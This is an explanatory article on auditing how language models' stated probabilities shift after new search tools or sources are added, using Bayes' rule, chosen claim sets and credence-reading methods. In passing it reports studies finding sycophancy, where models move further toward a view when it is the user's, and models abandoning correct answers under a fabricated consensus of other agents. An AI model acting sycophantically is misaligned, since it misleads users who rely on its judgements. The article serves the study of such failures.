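# Detecting unjustified belief change in language models after new sources or tools

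## What makes a change of belief unjustified

Large language models can assign a probability to almost any claim. That probability often changes when a developer connects the model to a new source or tool, such as a search engine, a collection of documents or a calculator. Some of these changes are justified by the new information, but others come from the wording of the request, the mere presence of the tool, or reading far too much into one article. Telling them apart requires a standard for how far a given piece of information should move a probability. The usual standard is Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability theory.

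Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.30 to the claim that a certain blood-pressure drug lowers the risk of dementia. Its developer adds a news search tool, and the model finds an article about a trial in which the drug seemed to work. It now gives the claim 0.90. Some increase was reasonable, but this one was probably too large, and a little arithmetic shows by how much.

### How far the article should move the model

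In philosophy, a credence is a degree of belief. For example, a person who is 80% confident of something has a credence of 0.8 in it (*Bayesian Epistemology*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Nobody can observe a language model's degree of belief directly, so a model's credence in a claim is defined more narrowly as the probability it assigns to the claim, as estimated by a stated method. In this example, the method is to ask the model for a number. The prior is the credence before the new material arrives, and the posterior is the credence afterwards. A belief shift is any difference between two readings, whatever caused it.

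The article counts in favour of the claim only if such articles turn up more often for true claims than for false ones. Suppose the search finds an encouraging article for 30 of every 100 true claims of this sort and for 10 of every 100 false ones. The article is then three times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, so its likelihood ratio is 3. Of 1,000 claims that each deserve a credence of 0.30, 300 are true and 700 are false. The search finds an encouraging article for 90 of the true claims and 70 of the false ones. So 90 of the 160 claims with an article are true, which supports a credence of about 0.56.

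Odds reach the same answer faster. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability of its negation, so a credence of 0.30 is odds of 3 to 7. Bayes' rule in its odds form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) sets out alongside the more familiar versions, is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Here, multiplying the prior odds of 3 to 7 by the article's likelihood ratio of 3 gives odds of 9 to 7, which is again a probability of 0.56. The model's answer of 0.90 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, and getting there from 3 to 7 takes a likelihood ratio of 21. The model updated as if the article's likelihood ratio were seven times its actual value.

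Taking the natural logarithm of the odds turns the multiplication into addition, and Arbital's *Bayes' rule* recommends this scale for judging the strength of evidence intuitively. In log odds, the prior is −0.85 and the article adds 1.10, so the posterior should be 0.25. The model moved by 3.04, and the article doesn't support 1.95 of that. Log odds are more informative than percentages when probabilities are near 0 or 1. If the model had started at 0.90 and made the same sevenfold mistake, it would have reported 0.995 instead of 0.964, a difference of only about three percentage points, even though it misread the article just as badly.

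The unjustified part of a belief change is the part that the content, reliability and independence of the new evidence do not support. Any estimate of its size is only as reliable as the estimate of the likelihood ratio. If the model had searched for "drug prevents dementia success", it would have found encouraging articles almost as often for false claims as for true ones, so the right likelihood ratio would be close to 1. People can reasonably disagree about whether this article has a likelihood ratio of 2 or 4. A ratio in that range might well justify an answer of 0.60, but not one of 0.90.

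### Moving too little

A large change of belief is not by itself evidence of a fault. The large change from 0.30 to 0.56 was correct, and a search tool that never changed a model's credence would be useless. A search that finds nothing can also justify a change. On the figures above, a search finds no encouraging article for 70% of true claims and 90% of false ones, so finding none should lower the model's credence from 0.30 to 0.25.

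A model can therefore also be wrong to barely change its belief. A model that reads the article and answers 0.32 has given it a weight of about 1.1 when it should have been 3. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, found that the same models, among them Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview, moved too little in some cases and too much in others. Each model answered a question, such as which of two latitudes belongs to a city, and then received advice from a fictitious second model with a stated accuracy. Because the prompt gave the accuracy, Bayes' rule determined how confident the model should end up. In the most thoroughly tested model, Gemma 3 12B, displaying its own first answer cut the rate at which it changed its mind from 32.5% to 13.1%. Yet the models also gave far more weight to advice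 that contradicted them than to advice that agreed with them, in a way that violates Bayes' rule. An auditor who only averaged the amount of change could miss both problems, because the two errors can cancel out.

### Kinds of unjustified change

A model can change a credence unjustifiably in five ways when it receives new material: it can move the credence without evidence, move it in the wrong direction, move it by the wrong amount, count the same evidence twice, or make the credence inconsistent with its other credences. A single change may combine several of these errors.

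The clearest case of belief change without evidence is a model whose credence in the drug claim rises as soon as its instructions mention the search tool, before any search. Social pressure is harder to judge, because a user who writes "I think this drug works" may know something, so some change could be justified. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) therefore attributed the same opinion either to the user or to an unnamed third party. The opinion carries much the same information in both cases, so any extra change when it is the user's is a sign of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whoever is asking. They found this extra change in several models, on tasks ranging from forecasting how a conversation would end to judging whether an action was moral.

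A change of belief in the wrong direction can be detected without precise measurement. If the article had reported a failed trial, with a likelihood ratio of one third, the credence should have fallen to about 0.13, and any rise would have been an error. Models do make this kind of mistake. In the forecasting experiments of *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), a model asked directly for the log likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence gave values that were too large and frequently had the wrong sign.

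Errors of size, such as the jump to 0.90, are subtler because the model changes its belief in the right direction but by the wrong amount. *BayesBench* (2026) reports that larger models could overshoot in a coin task, pushing their predictions towards the extremes while the Bayesian answer stayed moderate. The reasoning models in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) also over-reacted to new data, and the measurements ruled out the alternative explanation that they were giving their priors too much weight. Measuring an error of size requires a calculated Bayesian answer for comparison, which formal tests such as the one in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) provide.

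A model double counts evidence when the search returns the same agency story from two websites and it treats them as separate reports. Multiplying the odds by 3 for each report gives a probability of 0.79, but the correct figure is still 0.56 because the second copy adds no evidence.

Finally, the new credence may be inconsistent with the model's other credences. Suppose the model raises its credence in the drug claim to 0.56 but, when someone asks whether the drug fails to lower the risk, still answers 0.70, as it would have before. The two should add up to 1. The problem is traditionally illustrated with a bet. Someone with credence 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation should be willing to pay $75 for a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for one that pays $100 if it is false. The tickets cost $105 together and exactly one pays, so the buyer loses $5 either way. Credences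 that follow the rules of probability are called coherent. If credences are incoherent, at least one of them is wrong, but the incoherence doesn't show which.

### Justified and false, unjustified and true

These faults are different from being wrong about the drug. A model that moves to 0.56 has done everything right, yet the claim will still turn out false in 44% of such cases. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that a decision maker can hold inaccurate beliefs in good faith.

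If the drug does work, however, the model that leapt to 0.90 ends up closer to the truth than the careful one. The leap is still a mistake, and one way to see this is to average Brier scores over many similar cases, since a single outcome can be lucky. The Brier score is the squared difference between a credence and the claim's truth value (1 if true, 0 if false), so lower is better. On a true claim, 0.90 scores 0.01 and 0.56 scores 0.19. On a false one, 0.90 scores 0.81 and 0.56 scores 0.32. If 56% of the claims are true, as in cases like this one, the leaping model averages 0.36 and the careful model 0.25.

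A model can reach the right number even when its change of belief is unjustified. For example, a model that updates too little might have stopped at 0.40 if the user's enthusiasm hadn't pushed it up to the correct 0.56. Atwell and colleagues describe this pattern as being right for the wrong reason, and they found that the harm from sycophancy depends on whether a model already tends to over-update or under-update.

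Bayes' rule takes the prior as given, so a model can make a justified change and still be badly mistaken, as when it moves from 0.01 to 0.03 on a well-established medical fact after reading the article. *Bayesian Epistemology* calls the question of which priors are acceptable "the problem of the priors". Some Bayesians accept any coherent prior, while others also require it to be free from bias. Experimenters can avoid this dispute by supplying the prior themselves. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) does so because a rational posterior exists only relative to a prior. An audit cannot do this when the model brings its own priors, and judging the change does not settle whether the prior was acceptable.

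### Do the rules apply to language models?

Calling a language model's change of belief unjustified assumes that norms of rationality apply to the model. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue that whether they do depends on how the model was trained. They distinguish the irrational, which breaks rules that apply to it, from the arational, such as a toaster, to which the rules do not apply. They argue that a model trained only to predict text is arational, because its goal is to match its training data, which contain contradictions, and nothing requires it to be more consistent than the data. They accept that coherence is a genuine requirement for models given further training that rewards truthful answers. The internal states of such a model have truth as a goal, and incoherent credences serve that goal badly because some coherent set would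 be closer to the truth however things turned out.

They do not accept the same for updating. Bayes' rule is a rule for responding to evidence, which people get by perceiving the world or learning from one another. In their view, a language model on its own does neither, so the rule doesn't apply to it until someone explains what evidence is for a model. When engineers change a model's beliefs by retraining or editing it, the change is an outside intervention, like surgery, and is neither rational nor irrational. If they are right, a leap from 0.30 to 0.90 might be a nuisance, but only incoherence would be a failure of rationality.

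The argument looks strongest for retraining and editing, and weaker for a model with a search tool. The news article's content depends partly on what happened in the trial, and a person who read it would be learning from others in a way that Hofweber and colleagues allow. They could reply that text in a prompt is still not evidence *for the model*.

Wu (2026) argues in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* that Bayes' rule describes how probabilities change over claims that already mean something to the learner. It does not explain how the learner came to grasp those claims, whether it can put them to general use, or whether it believes them. Wu imagines two systems that start with the same prior, see the same evidence and always report the same posterior. One uses that posterior to carry out a further task, while the other ignores it and fails the task in half of the possible situations.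 A model could therefore pass every test of updating and still not act on its stated credences. Failing a test is also ambiguous, because Wu notes that a changed answer may reflect a recomputed response or a switch of conversational role, with no change in the model's commitments. Wu also observes that a model that learns only from text has evidence about reports of events, and events are not reported as often as they happen. This makes it harder for models and human readers alike to assign a likelihood ratio to a news article.

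A model's credences can be defined by measurement. Atwell and colleagues use "beliefs" to mean the probabilities a model gives when prompted. They call these behavioural commitments and make no claim about inner states. If a model answers 0.70 and later 0.95 with no evidence in between, something is wrong with the answers, whatever produced them, and they would mislead a doctor who relied on them. This definition seems enough for an audit. Under it, "the model should have said 0.56" is a claim about what a user can safely rely on, and it does not depend on whether the model is rational in the philosophers' sense.

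The reply depends on the measured numbers being related to the model's other behavior, and for strong models they are. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 16 differently worded requests about each of 500 cases in three areas, one of which was screening patients for kidney disease. Some requests asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. For the most capable models, a single number inferred from some of the answers predicted the others well, ranking pairs of outcomes correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models, so the reply has less support there. However, Yamin and colleagues found that in clinical diagnosis tasks, models' decisions revealed information about the patient's condition that their stated probabilities left out, although the gap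 was small for the strongest models.

Defining credences by measurement leaves open whether models have credences in the ordinary sense and whether the measurements detect them. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, think it plausible that models have such credences but find the evidence inconclusive, and they doubt that the common methods would detect them. Hofweber and colleagues, for instance, compute a credence by asking the model whether a claim is true and dividing the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", with synonyms included. Keeling and Street object that this ignores "probably" and "unsure", which are legitimate answers, and that rewording the question changes the result. Researchers also cannot use the standard way of getting honest reports from human subjects. As *Standards for Belief Representations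 in LLMs* (2024) explains, that method pays people according to a rule under which honesty earns the most, and it presupposes someone who wants the money.

A measured credence may also belong partly to the model and partly to the particular run. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and asked for a probability after each stretch of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which stretch of reasoning the model happened to produce. Two measurements of the same model can therefore differ even when it has received no new information between them.

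## Choosing the claims to track

An auditor can detect belief changes only in the claims they track. A news search tool might alter the drug model's credences about the drug's benefits, side effects, price and thousands of other matters, and nobody can measure them all. The choice of claims also affects the result. If the news articles support every tracked claim, a model that becomes more confident about everything will look as if it has learned something.

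### Why nobody can log everything a model believes

Ideally, software would read a model's internal workings and list its beliefs, so no one would have to choose which claims to track. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) calls this "thought logging". A proposition is a claim that can be true or false, such as "the drug lowers the risk of dementia". A propositional attitude is a stance towards a proposition, such as believing it, wanting it to be true or giving it a probability of 0.30. Propositional interpretability explains AI systems in terms of these attitudes. In Chalmers's sample log, a chess program has the goal of winning, judges with credence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and makes the move.

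Chalmers argues that knowing which concepts are active in a system is not enough to determine what it represents. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. The system's attitude toward a proposition matters too, since it can represent the proposition as a goal, a belief or a supposition it is only exploring.

A complete log of a system's beliefs is probably impossible, because there may be infinitely many of them. For example, anyone who believes that Paris is in France arguably also believes that Paris is in France or the drug works, and any other claim could replace the one about the drug. Chalmers suggests logging only the judgments that are active at a given moment, the most significant attitudes, or those that meet a chosen criterion. An auditor's claim set is a handmade log of the third kind. It is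 a fixed list of true-or-false statements, and the auditor reads the system's credence in each one before and after the change.

Even a shortened log is beyond the methods Chalmers reviews. Causal tracing, which locates a stored fact by corrupting and then restoring parts of the model's computation, handles one fact at a time. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, usually need separate training for each proposition, on examples whose truth is already known. Sparse autoencoders re-express activations as a short list of active features and need no list of claims in advance, but the features mostly correspond to concepts rather than whole propositions. A model's written reasoning is in whole sentences, but it is often an inaccurate account of the internal process and omits important attitudes. Chalmers expects the project to take decades. An auditor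 who brings a list of claims has an easier task, because several of these methods can work on propositions specified in advance.

### Four places to look for claims

The auditor can draw claims from the decisions the model will take, the content of the new source, the neighbours of a central claim, and the model's own outputs or activations. Each of these favours some claims over others.

Starting from the decisions the model will make keeps the list of claims relevant. In an example from *Semantic Bayesian World Models* (2026), a security camera detects a person carrying a box at a garden gate at 22:04, and a software agent must decide whether to raise the alarm. The vision model gives 0.99 for a person, 0.82 for a box and 0.4 for a uniform, but these numbers do not distinguish a late delivery from a burglary. To do that, the agent needs credences in other claims, such as that the box is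 a parcel.

The same approach shows which changes in the drug model would matter. Suppose a doctor will prescribe the drug on the model's advice. Prescribing it produces 3 units of benefit if the drug prevents dementia and 1 unit of harm if it does not. If p is the model's credence that the drug prevents dementia, prescribing is worthwhile when 3p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above 0.25. A rise in p from 0.30 to 0.90 would not change the decision, but a fall from 0.30 to 0.20 would reverse it. However, this approach covers only the decisions the auditor has foreseen. If a patient later asks about combining the drug with another one, the list of tracked claims may contain nothing relevant.

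The new source is the natural place to find claims whose credences will move. The auditor can read a sample of the news articles and write down what they report, without showing the articles to the model. With a live search engine, the auditor can run likely queries and use the results as the sample. However, news articles about drugs tend to report successes, so a rise in credence is justified for most claims taken from them. To correct for this, the auditor can word about half of the claims so that the articles count against them, and add some claims that the articles do not address.

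Neighbours of a central claim show whether a change in belief has spread as far as it should. A logical neighbour follows from the claim or conflicts with it, while a thematic neighbour only shares its subject. Hase, Diab and colleagues (2023) drew such connections as "belief graphs" in *Methods for Measuring, Updating, and Visualizing Factual Beliefs in Language Models* and found only limited consistency between the models' factual beliefs. This approach depends heavily on the choice of central claim. If that claim is about dementia, auditors could miss a change in the model's credence about kidney damage. Auditors often ask a language model to write the neighbours, and it will probably favour well-known connections.

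An auditor can find claims they had not thought of by asking the model what its recommendation depends on, or by extracting claims from its written reasoning, but will miss whatever the model leaves out. Activations might fill some of these gaps. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reviews methods that describe activations in natural language. One of them, the logit lens, applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer to show which words are emerging there. Others can produce whole sentences. *Activation Oracles* (2025) introduced language models trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one module to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the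 description. Their method is closer to thought logging because nobody has to supply the questions.

These tools make mistakes, and none of them establishes whether the state it describes meets the standards for a belief. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, report that existing oracles hallucinate and give vague answers. They are also hard to evaluate because they may reconstruct the input text from the activations and answer from that. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. For choosing claims, the blind spots are worse than the hallucinations because a missed claim never reaches the list. An invented claim only wastes a place on the list, since the auditor will measure the model's credence in it separately.

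### What neighbours reveal about stability

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, tested whether a model's answers to neighbouring questions can predict which of its answers will survive misleading context. They took 995 questions that the open-weight model Qwen3-30B had answered correctly 30 times out of 30, then showed it a fabricated discussion in which every other AI agent gave the same wrong answer. Its accuracy fell to 33.8%. Some loss of confidence may have been reasonable, because agreement among other systems is a kind of evidence. But the 30 identical answers did not indicate how easily the model would switch.

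For their main dataset, Xu and colleagues collected 2,000 questions about facts that do not change over time, divided equally between science, arts and culture, social science and sport. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote neighbour questions of three types for each fact:

- An entity prerequisite asks whether the correct answer has a certain attribute, such as a location or profession.
- A logical implication asks about something that the correct answer settles.
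- A thematic association is a multiple-choice question that separates the correct answer from similar ones.

A model then rejected questions that used pronouns or merely reworded the original. A solver also had to reach the expected answer without seeing the rationale. A model with web search checked the surviving questions, and at least two of three human experts had to approve each one. About eight neighbours per fact remained.

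Their score, Neighbor-Consistency Belief, combines accuracy on the original question with accuracy on its m neighbours:

score = p(target) × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

Each p is the share of repeated samples in which the model answers correctly, with 30 samples for the target and 10 for each neighbour. The second factor is a geometric mean, so a single weak neighbour lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary average. If a model always gets the target right and scores 1.0, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2 on four neighbours, its score is 0.65, although the neighbours' ordinary average is 0.78. If the model never gets one of the neighbours right, its score is zero.

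In one case the score can detect, a model consistently answered that a railroad began in Belfast, in Waldo County, Maine, but answered no when asked directly whether Belfast is in Waldo County. After reading a passage that placed Burnham Junction in Waldo County, it changed its answer for the railroad's starting point to Burnham Junction.

The score predicted stability fairly well. Xu and colleagues took the facts that each model had initially answered with perfect consistency and compared the highest-scoring 35% with the lowest-scoring 35%. The interfering context came either from another AI agent or from a document attributed to a source such as a blog or an academic journal. The table gives the percentage fall in accuracy when the models answered directly.

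| Model | Agent: low score | Agent: high score | Document: low score | Document: high score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 25.7 | 16.0 | 20.5 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 28.8 | 17.6 | 24.3 | 14.6 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 22.6 | 11.3 | 22.1 | 12.3 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 28.3 | 18.7 | 19.3 | 11.8 |

The high-scoring facts were more stable in every comparison, but still far from fully stable. They were also easier and better known, with a median popularity of about 7 out of 10, compared with 4 for the low-scoring facts. Familiarity might therefore explain part of the difference in stability, and the comparison in the table does not separate the two explanations.

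The score has limited use in an audit of new information. It counts correct answers, so an auditor cannot apply it to the drug claim until someone knows whether the drug works. A model whose beliefs fit together perfectly but were false would also score low. The procedure for building neighbourhoods is easier to reuse, because an auditor can write the neighbours in the same way and measure the model's credence in each one instead of marking its answers.

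### Checking a claim before adding it

Each candidate claim should have clear truth conditions, a date, similar credences when reworded, and a negation whose credence complements its own.

"The drug works" lacks clear truth conditions, because two experts could agree on all the data and still disagree about whether it is true. A better version is "Among people over 60 with high blood pressure, taking the drug for five years lowers the rate of dementia diagnoses compared with a placebo." The claim should also make sense on its own. Xu and colleagues required every neighbour question to name its subject, so "Is it located in Maine?" would not have qualified.

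Including a date in a claim keeps its meaning the same between readings. Xu and colleagues turned questions such as "Who is the CEO?" into questions about a named company in a particular year, and they excluded facts that change. An audit of a search tool cannot exclude such facts, since looking up recent events is one of the tool's main purposes. For a claim such as "The regulator has approved the drug for preventing dementia," the model may raise its credence only because an article shows that today's date is two years later than it had assumed. "The regulator approved the drug for preventing dementia before 1 January 2026" avoids this problem.

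To check stability under rewording, the auditor asks for the model's credence in several versions of the claim that mean the same thing. If the answers range from 0.30 to 0.60, a later rise of 0.10 will be hard to interpret. The auditor also asks for the credence that the claim is false, which should add up to about 1 with the credence that it is true. The negation needs careful wording. "The drug raises the risk of dementia" is not the negation of "The drug lowers the risk of dementia", because the drug might have no effect, so the credences in these two claims could properly add up to much less than 1.

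A claim may fail either of these last checks because of a problem with the model rather than the claim. If the auditor discards every claim on which the model is erratic, the audit will cover only the beliefs the model handles well, and a later test of coherence will find few problems. A reasonable policy is to rewrite a failing claim once or twice. If people agree that the versions mean the same thing and the model still treats them differently, the claim should stay on the list with a note of the failure.

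### Unrelated claims and a frozen list

Turning on a tool can change a model's answers to questions that have nothing to do with what the tool finds. For example, the longer instructions might make the model more confident in general or push all its answers towards 0.50. Control claims, which the new material does not bear on, help reveal such effects. If on-topic credences rise by an average of 0.40 in log odds and the controls rise by 0.15, the content of the articles probably accounts for only about 0.25 of the on-topic rise.

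That subtraction works only if the controls would respond to the general effect in the same way as the other claims, so they should be similar in wording, starting credence and familiarity. Better-known facts were more stable in Xu and colleagues' experiments, so using famous facts as controls could make a general shift look smaller than it is. The controls must also be unrelated to the material the model sees. A general search engine could return a page about almost anything, so the auditor should check the retrieved pages and set aside any control they address.

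The auditor should fix the list of claims and their exact wording before turning on the tool. Otherwise the auditor may add the claims that moved most, some of which will have moved by chance. Suppose an auditor reads 1,000 credences twice with no new information in between, and the differences follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05. The 50 largest rises will average about 0.10. Someone who saw only those 50 claims would conclude that the model had become more confident, even though the average change across all 1,000 was zero. If a claim later proves important, the auditor can record it on a separate list but should not count it in the original comparison.

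### Possibilities the model had not considered

Sometimes a new source raises a possibility missing from both the list and the model's earlier answers. Suppose people who take the drug develop less dementia. The model gives a credence of 0.6 to A, that the drug protects the brain, and 0.4 to B, that the difference is due to chance. An article then suggests C, that doctors mostly prescribed the drug to patients who were already healthier. If the model gives C a credence of 0.5, only 0.5 remains for A and B, which might fall to 0.3 and 0.2.

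Ordinary updating cannot produce this change, because the original credences in A and B added up to 1 and no likelihood ratio can raise C's probability from zero. The change can still be justified, because A remains one and a half times as probable as B. Bayesian learning normally removes possibilities, but *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) develops a theory of how people's beliefs change when they become aware of new ones, in which the ratios between their old probabilities stay the same. If the model later learned that C was false, Bayes' rule would return A and B to 0.6 and 0.4.

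Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about rational choice. The most important is that discovering a new possibility does not change how someone ranks two options that differ only in situations the person already knew about. Their theory does not determine how probable the new possibility should be, and they reply that standard Bayesian theory does not determine the prior either. So in an audit, an unchanged ratio between A and B does not justify giving C a credence of 0.5. If C deserved only 0.1, A and B should have fallen only to 0.54 and 0.36.

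In this example, the ratio of A's probability to B's stays the same, so neither claim has become less likely relative to the other. An auditor who looked only at log odds would miss this, because A's fall by 1.25 and B's by 0.98, which looks like evidence against both claims, and stronger evidence against A.

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that rationality does not always require keeping the ratio. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house after claiming to be working late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Someone then points out that they might be planning a surprise party for you. This new possibility bears on how the old ones compare, so the ratio should change, making an affair less probable relative to their simply being warm friends.

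One response is to separate the discovery of a possibility from the evidence that comes with it. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) adds a step of ordinary conditioning to the rule. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) describes a software memory for AI agents that works similarly. It gives an unfamiliar value a small probability, rescales the others in proportion and then applies Bayes' rule. In the drug example, suppose the article also reports a larger sample, which makes the data half as probable under B as under A or C. The credences in A, B and C then go from 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 to about 0.33, 0.11 and 0.56, and the new data justify doubling the ratio of A to B. Steele and Stefánsson reject the two-step account for their own examples because nothing seems to happen at the second step that would explain the further change. That objection has less force when an article contains both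 a new idea and new data.

A harder problem is deciding which ratios to keep. Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, compares two cases with the same formal structure. In the first, you hear singing in a flat and think the singer is equally likely to be the landlord or Bob, the only tenant you know of. When you realise there may be another tenant, it seems natural to lower both credences equally. In the second, you give 0.5 to heads and 0.5 to tails, and assume that tails always shows a lion. You then learn that some coins have Stonehenge on the tails side. Your credence in heads should stay at 0.5, and only your credence in seeing a lion should fall. Mahtani concludes that no plausible restriction of the rule gives the right answer in both cases. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, replies that a person must work out how the new possibility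 fits among the old ones before assigning probabilities. An auditor can do the same by writing down whether C is a version of A, a version of B or a rival to both, and then checking the ratios.

Other exceptions also matter for audits. Schipper (2025) shows that someone who is even slightly unsure of their prior may seem to break the rule, because a new possibility can lead them to adopt a different prior. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) notes the objection that people may reveal a possibility strategically. A rival drug company might publicise C to draw attention away from A, and a careful reader would take that motive into account. The unchanged ratio is therefore best treated as a default, to be dropped when there is a specific reason to think the new possibility favours one of the old claims.

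It is also hard to know whether a possibility is new to a language model. A model trained on medical literature has almost certainly encountered the idea that healthier patients receive a drug more often, even if it mentioned only A and B. The auditor can find out more by including a catch-all claim, such as "The main explanation is something other than A or B." If the model initially gives this claim a probability of 0.05, the claim already covers C, so Bayes' rule applies. Raising C from at most 0.05 to 0.5 would require a likelihood ratio of at least 19, and an article that merely mentions the idea is unlikely to be such strong evidence.

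### A set of 120 claims

For the drug model, a workable set might contain 60 claims on the topic, 30 claims logically related to those, and 30 controls. The following table shows one such set.

| Group | How to choose the claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 60 on topic | 20 from decisions, 20 from sampled articles, 10 thematic neighbours, 10 from the model's outputs or activations | "Among people over 60 with high blood pressure, taking the drug for five years lowers the rate of dementia diagnoses compared with a placebo." |
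| 30 logical relatives | The negation, a stronger version and a weaker version of each of 10 central claims | Stronger: the same claim with "by at least 20%" added |
| 30 controls | 15 from unrelated areas of medicine and 15 from outside medicine, matched to on-topic claims | "More than 50,000 people attended the 1990 football World Cup final." |

The on-topic group should include, for each set of rival explanations, a catch-all claim that some other explanation is correct. The auditor should record where each claim came from, since a rise in confidence only among claims taken from the articles means something different from a rise across the whole topic.

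The logical relatives allow simple checks, because a claim must be at least as probable as its stronger version and no more probable than its weaker version. Larger generated sets of linked questions can test coherence more thoroughly. Three relatives per central claim is few, but Xu and colleagues could still tell more stable facts from less stable ones after randomly discarding 80% of the neighbours.

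Dividing the controls between medicine and other subjects helps identify the cause of a general shift. If only the medical controls rise, reading about one successful drug may have made the model more optimistic about medicine in general. Thirty controls are enough to detect a moderate shift across the group. If individual controls vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.5 in log odds, their average has a standard error of about 0.09. A general rise of 0.2, enough to move a credence from 0.50 to 0.55, would then be a little over two standard errors. The same calculation would understate the standard error for the 60 on-topic claims, because they all concern one drug and a single article could move many of them together.

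## Reading probabilities from what the model says and does

After fixing the list of claims, the auditor needs to estimate the model's credence in each one. Five methods use only the model's outputs. The auditor can ask for a number, look up the probabilities the model gives to the words "true" and "false", count how often it gives each answer over repeated runs, have a second model judge its text, or offer it a choice that depends on whether the claim is true. Unlike these methods, probes need access to the model's internal activations.

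| Reading | What it measures | Access needed | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | The probability the model writes when asked | Text output | Round numbers, extreme answers, sensitivity to wording |
| Token probabilities | How the model divides its next word between "true" and "false" | Next-word probabilities | Earlier text shifts it, and it misses conclusions that take reasoning |
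| Answer frequency | How often the model gives each answer | Text output from many runs | A model that is 70% sure may answer "true" every time |
| Second model's judgement | How confident the text looks to another model | Text output and a second model | The second model's own beliefs affect its judgement |
| Choice of action | The probability at which the model switches options | Text output for many versions of a decision | Preferences can look like beliefs |

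### Stated numbers and the ceiling at 100%

Asking the model to state a probability takes the least work, and for strong models it is probably the best default. In the best models that Smolin and Wilder tested, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of the credence inferred from many answers. In weak models, it was a much worse substitute.

The probabilities that models state are coarse, however, and often extreme. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, points out that if a model reports a prior of 100%, supporting evidence cannot raise it. Suppose a model's credence in a claim is really 0.98, but it rounds to the nearest 5% and reports 100%. An article with a likelihood ratio of 3 should raise the credence to 0.993, which the model also reports as 100%. The auditor sees no change, although the log odds rose by 1.10, as much as in a move from 0.30 to 0.56. An article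 with a likelihood ratio of one third would lower the credence to 0.94, and the report would fall to 95%. Across many such claims, the model would seem to respond only to evidence against them. Converting the reports to log odds doesn't help, because 100% corresponds to infinite log odds.

If the auditor can see next-word probabilities, they can recover some of the detail that rounding removes. Models write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and each digit of a stated probability usually has close competitors. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that starts the model's answer with "0." and averages over the ten digits that could come next:

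credence = P(0) × 0.05 + P(1) × 0.15 + … + P(9) × 0.95

If the model gives "9" a probability of 0.6 and "8" a probability of 0.4, the result is 0.91. If these change to 0.8 and 0.2 after the model reads an article, the result rises to 0.93, even though "9" is still the most likely digit. This version reduces the rounding problem, but its result can never exceed 0.95. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) uses the tens and units digits together. In tests on Qwen3-32B, this worked about as well as repeatedly sampling the stated number.

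### How one sentence moves a stated probability

Asking for several estimates at once might also reduce extreme answers. Jhang tested this in October 2026 on 240 pairs, each a short situation and a hypothesis about it. Each pair came with two human-written sentences, one meant to strengthen the hypothesis and one meant to weaken it. In Jhang's example, wet ground and open umbrellas suggest rain, and news of a nearby water-splashing festival weakens that conclusion.

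The study covered 15 configurations, each a model run in a particular way. Two small models that Jhang ran locally, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-2 7B, received all 240 pairs, and the other 13 configurations received 120. Each prior and posterior came from a separate call, so the model never saw its earlier answer. The difference between them compares answers to two inputs and does not show a model revising its view within one conversation. This difference also includes noise. When Jhang repeated identical questions for 20 pairs, the two answers differed by an average of 9.6 percentage points for Qwen3-8B, 7.7 for OLMo-2 and 2.3 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

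Jhang counted a change as positive if it went in the labelled direction, and averaged the changes after the strengthening and weakening sentences. The prior cancels out:

movement = ½ × (posterior after strengthening − posterior after weakening)

In all 15 configurations, the probabilities moved in the right direction on average, by 16 to 29 points. But this average can hide cases where the prior was too high to rise much further. A model that starts at 100%, stays there after a strengthening sentence and falls to 60% after a weakening one scores 20 points, and so does a model that starts at 80% and reaches the same two posteriors. Separate figures for each direction can reveal the difference. OLMo-2's probabilities rose by 14.4 points after strengthening sentences and fell by 25.6 after weakening ones, and high priors could help explain this asymmetry. The model also gave exactly the same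 probability before and after 29% of the sentences.

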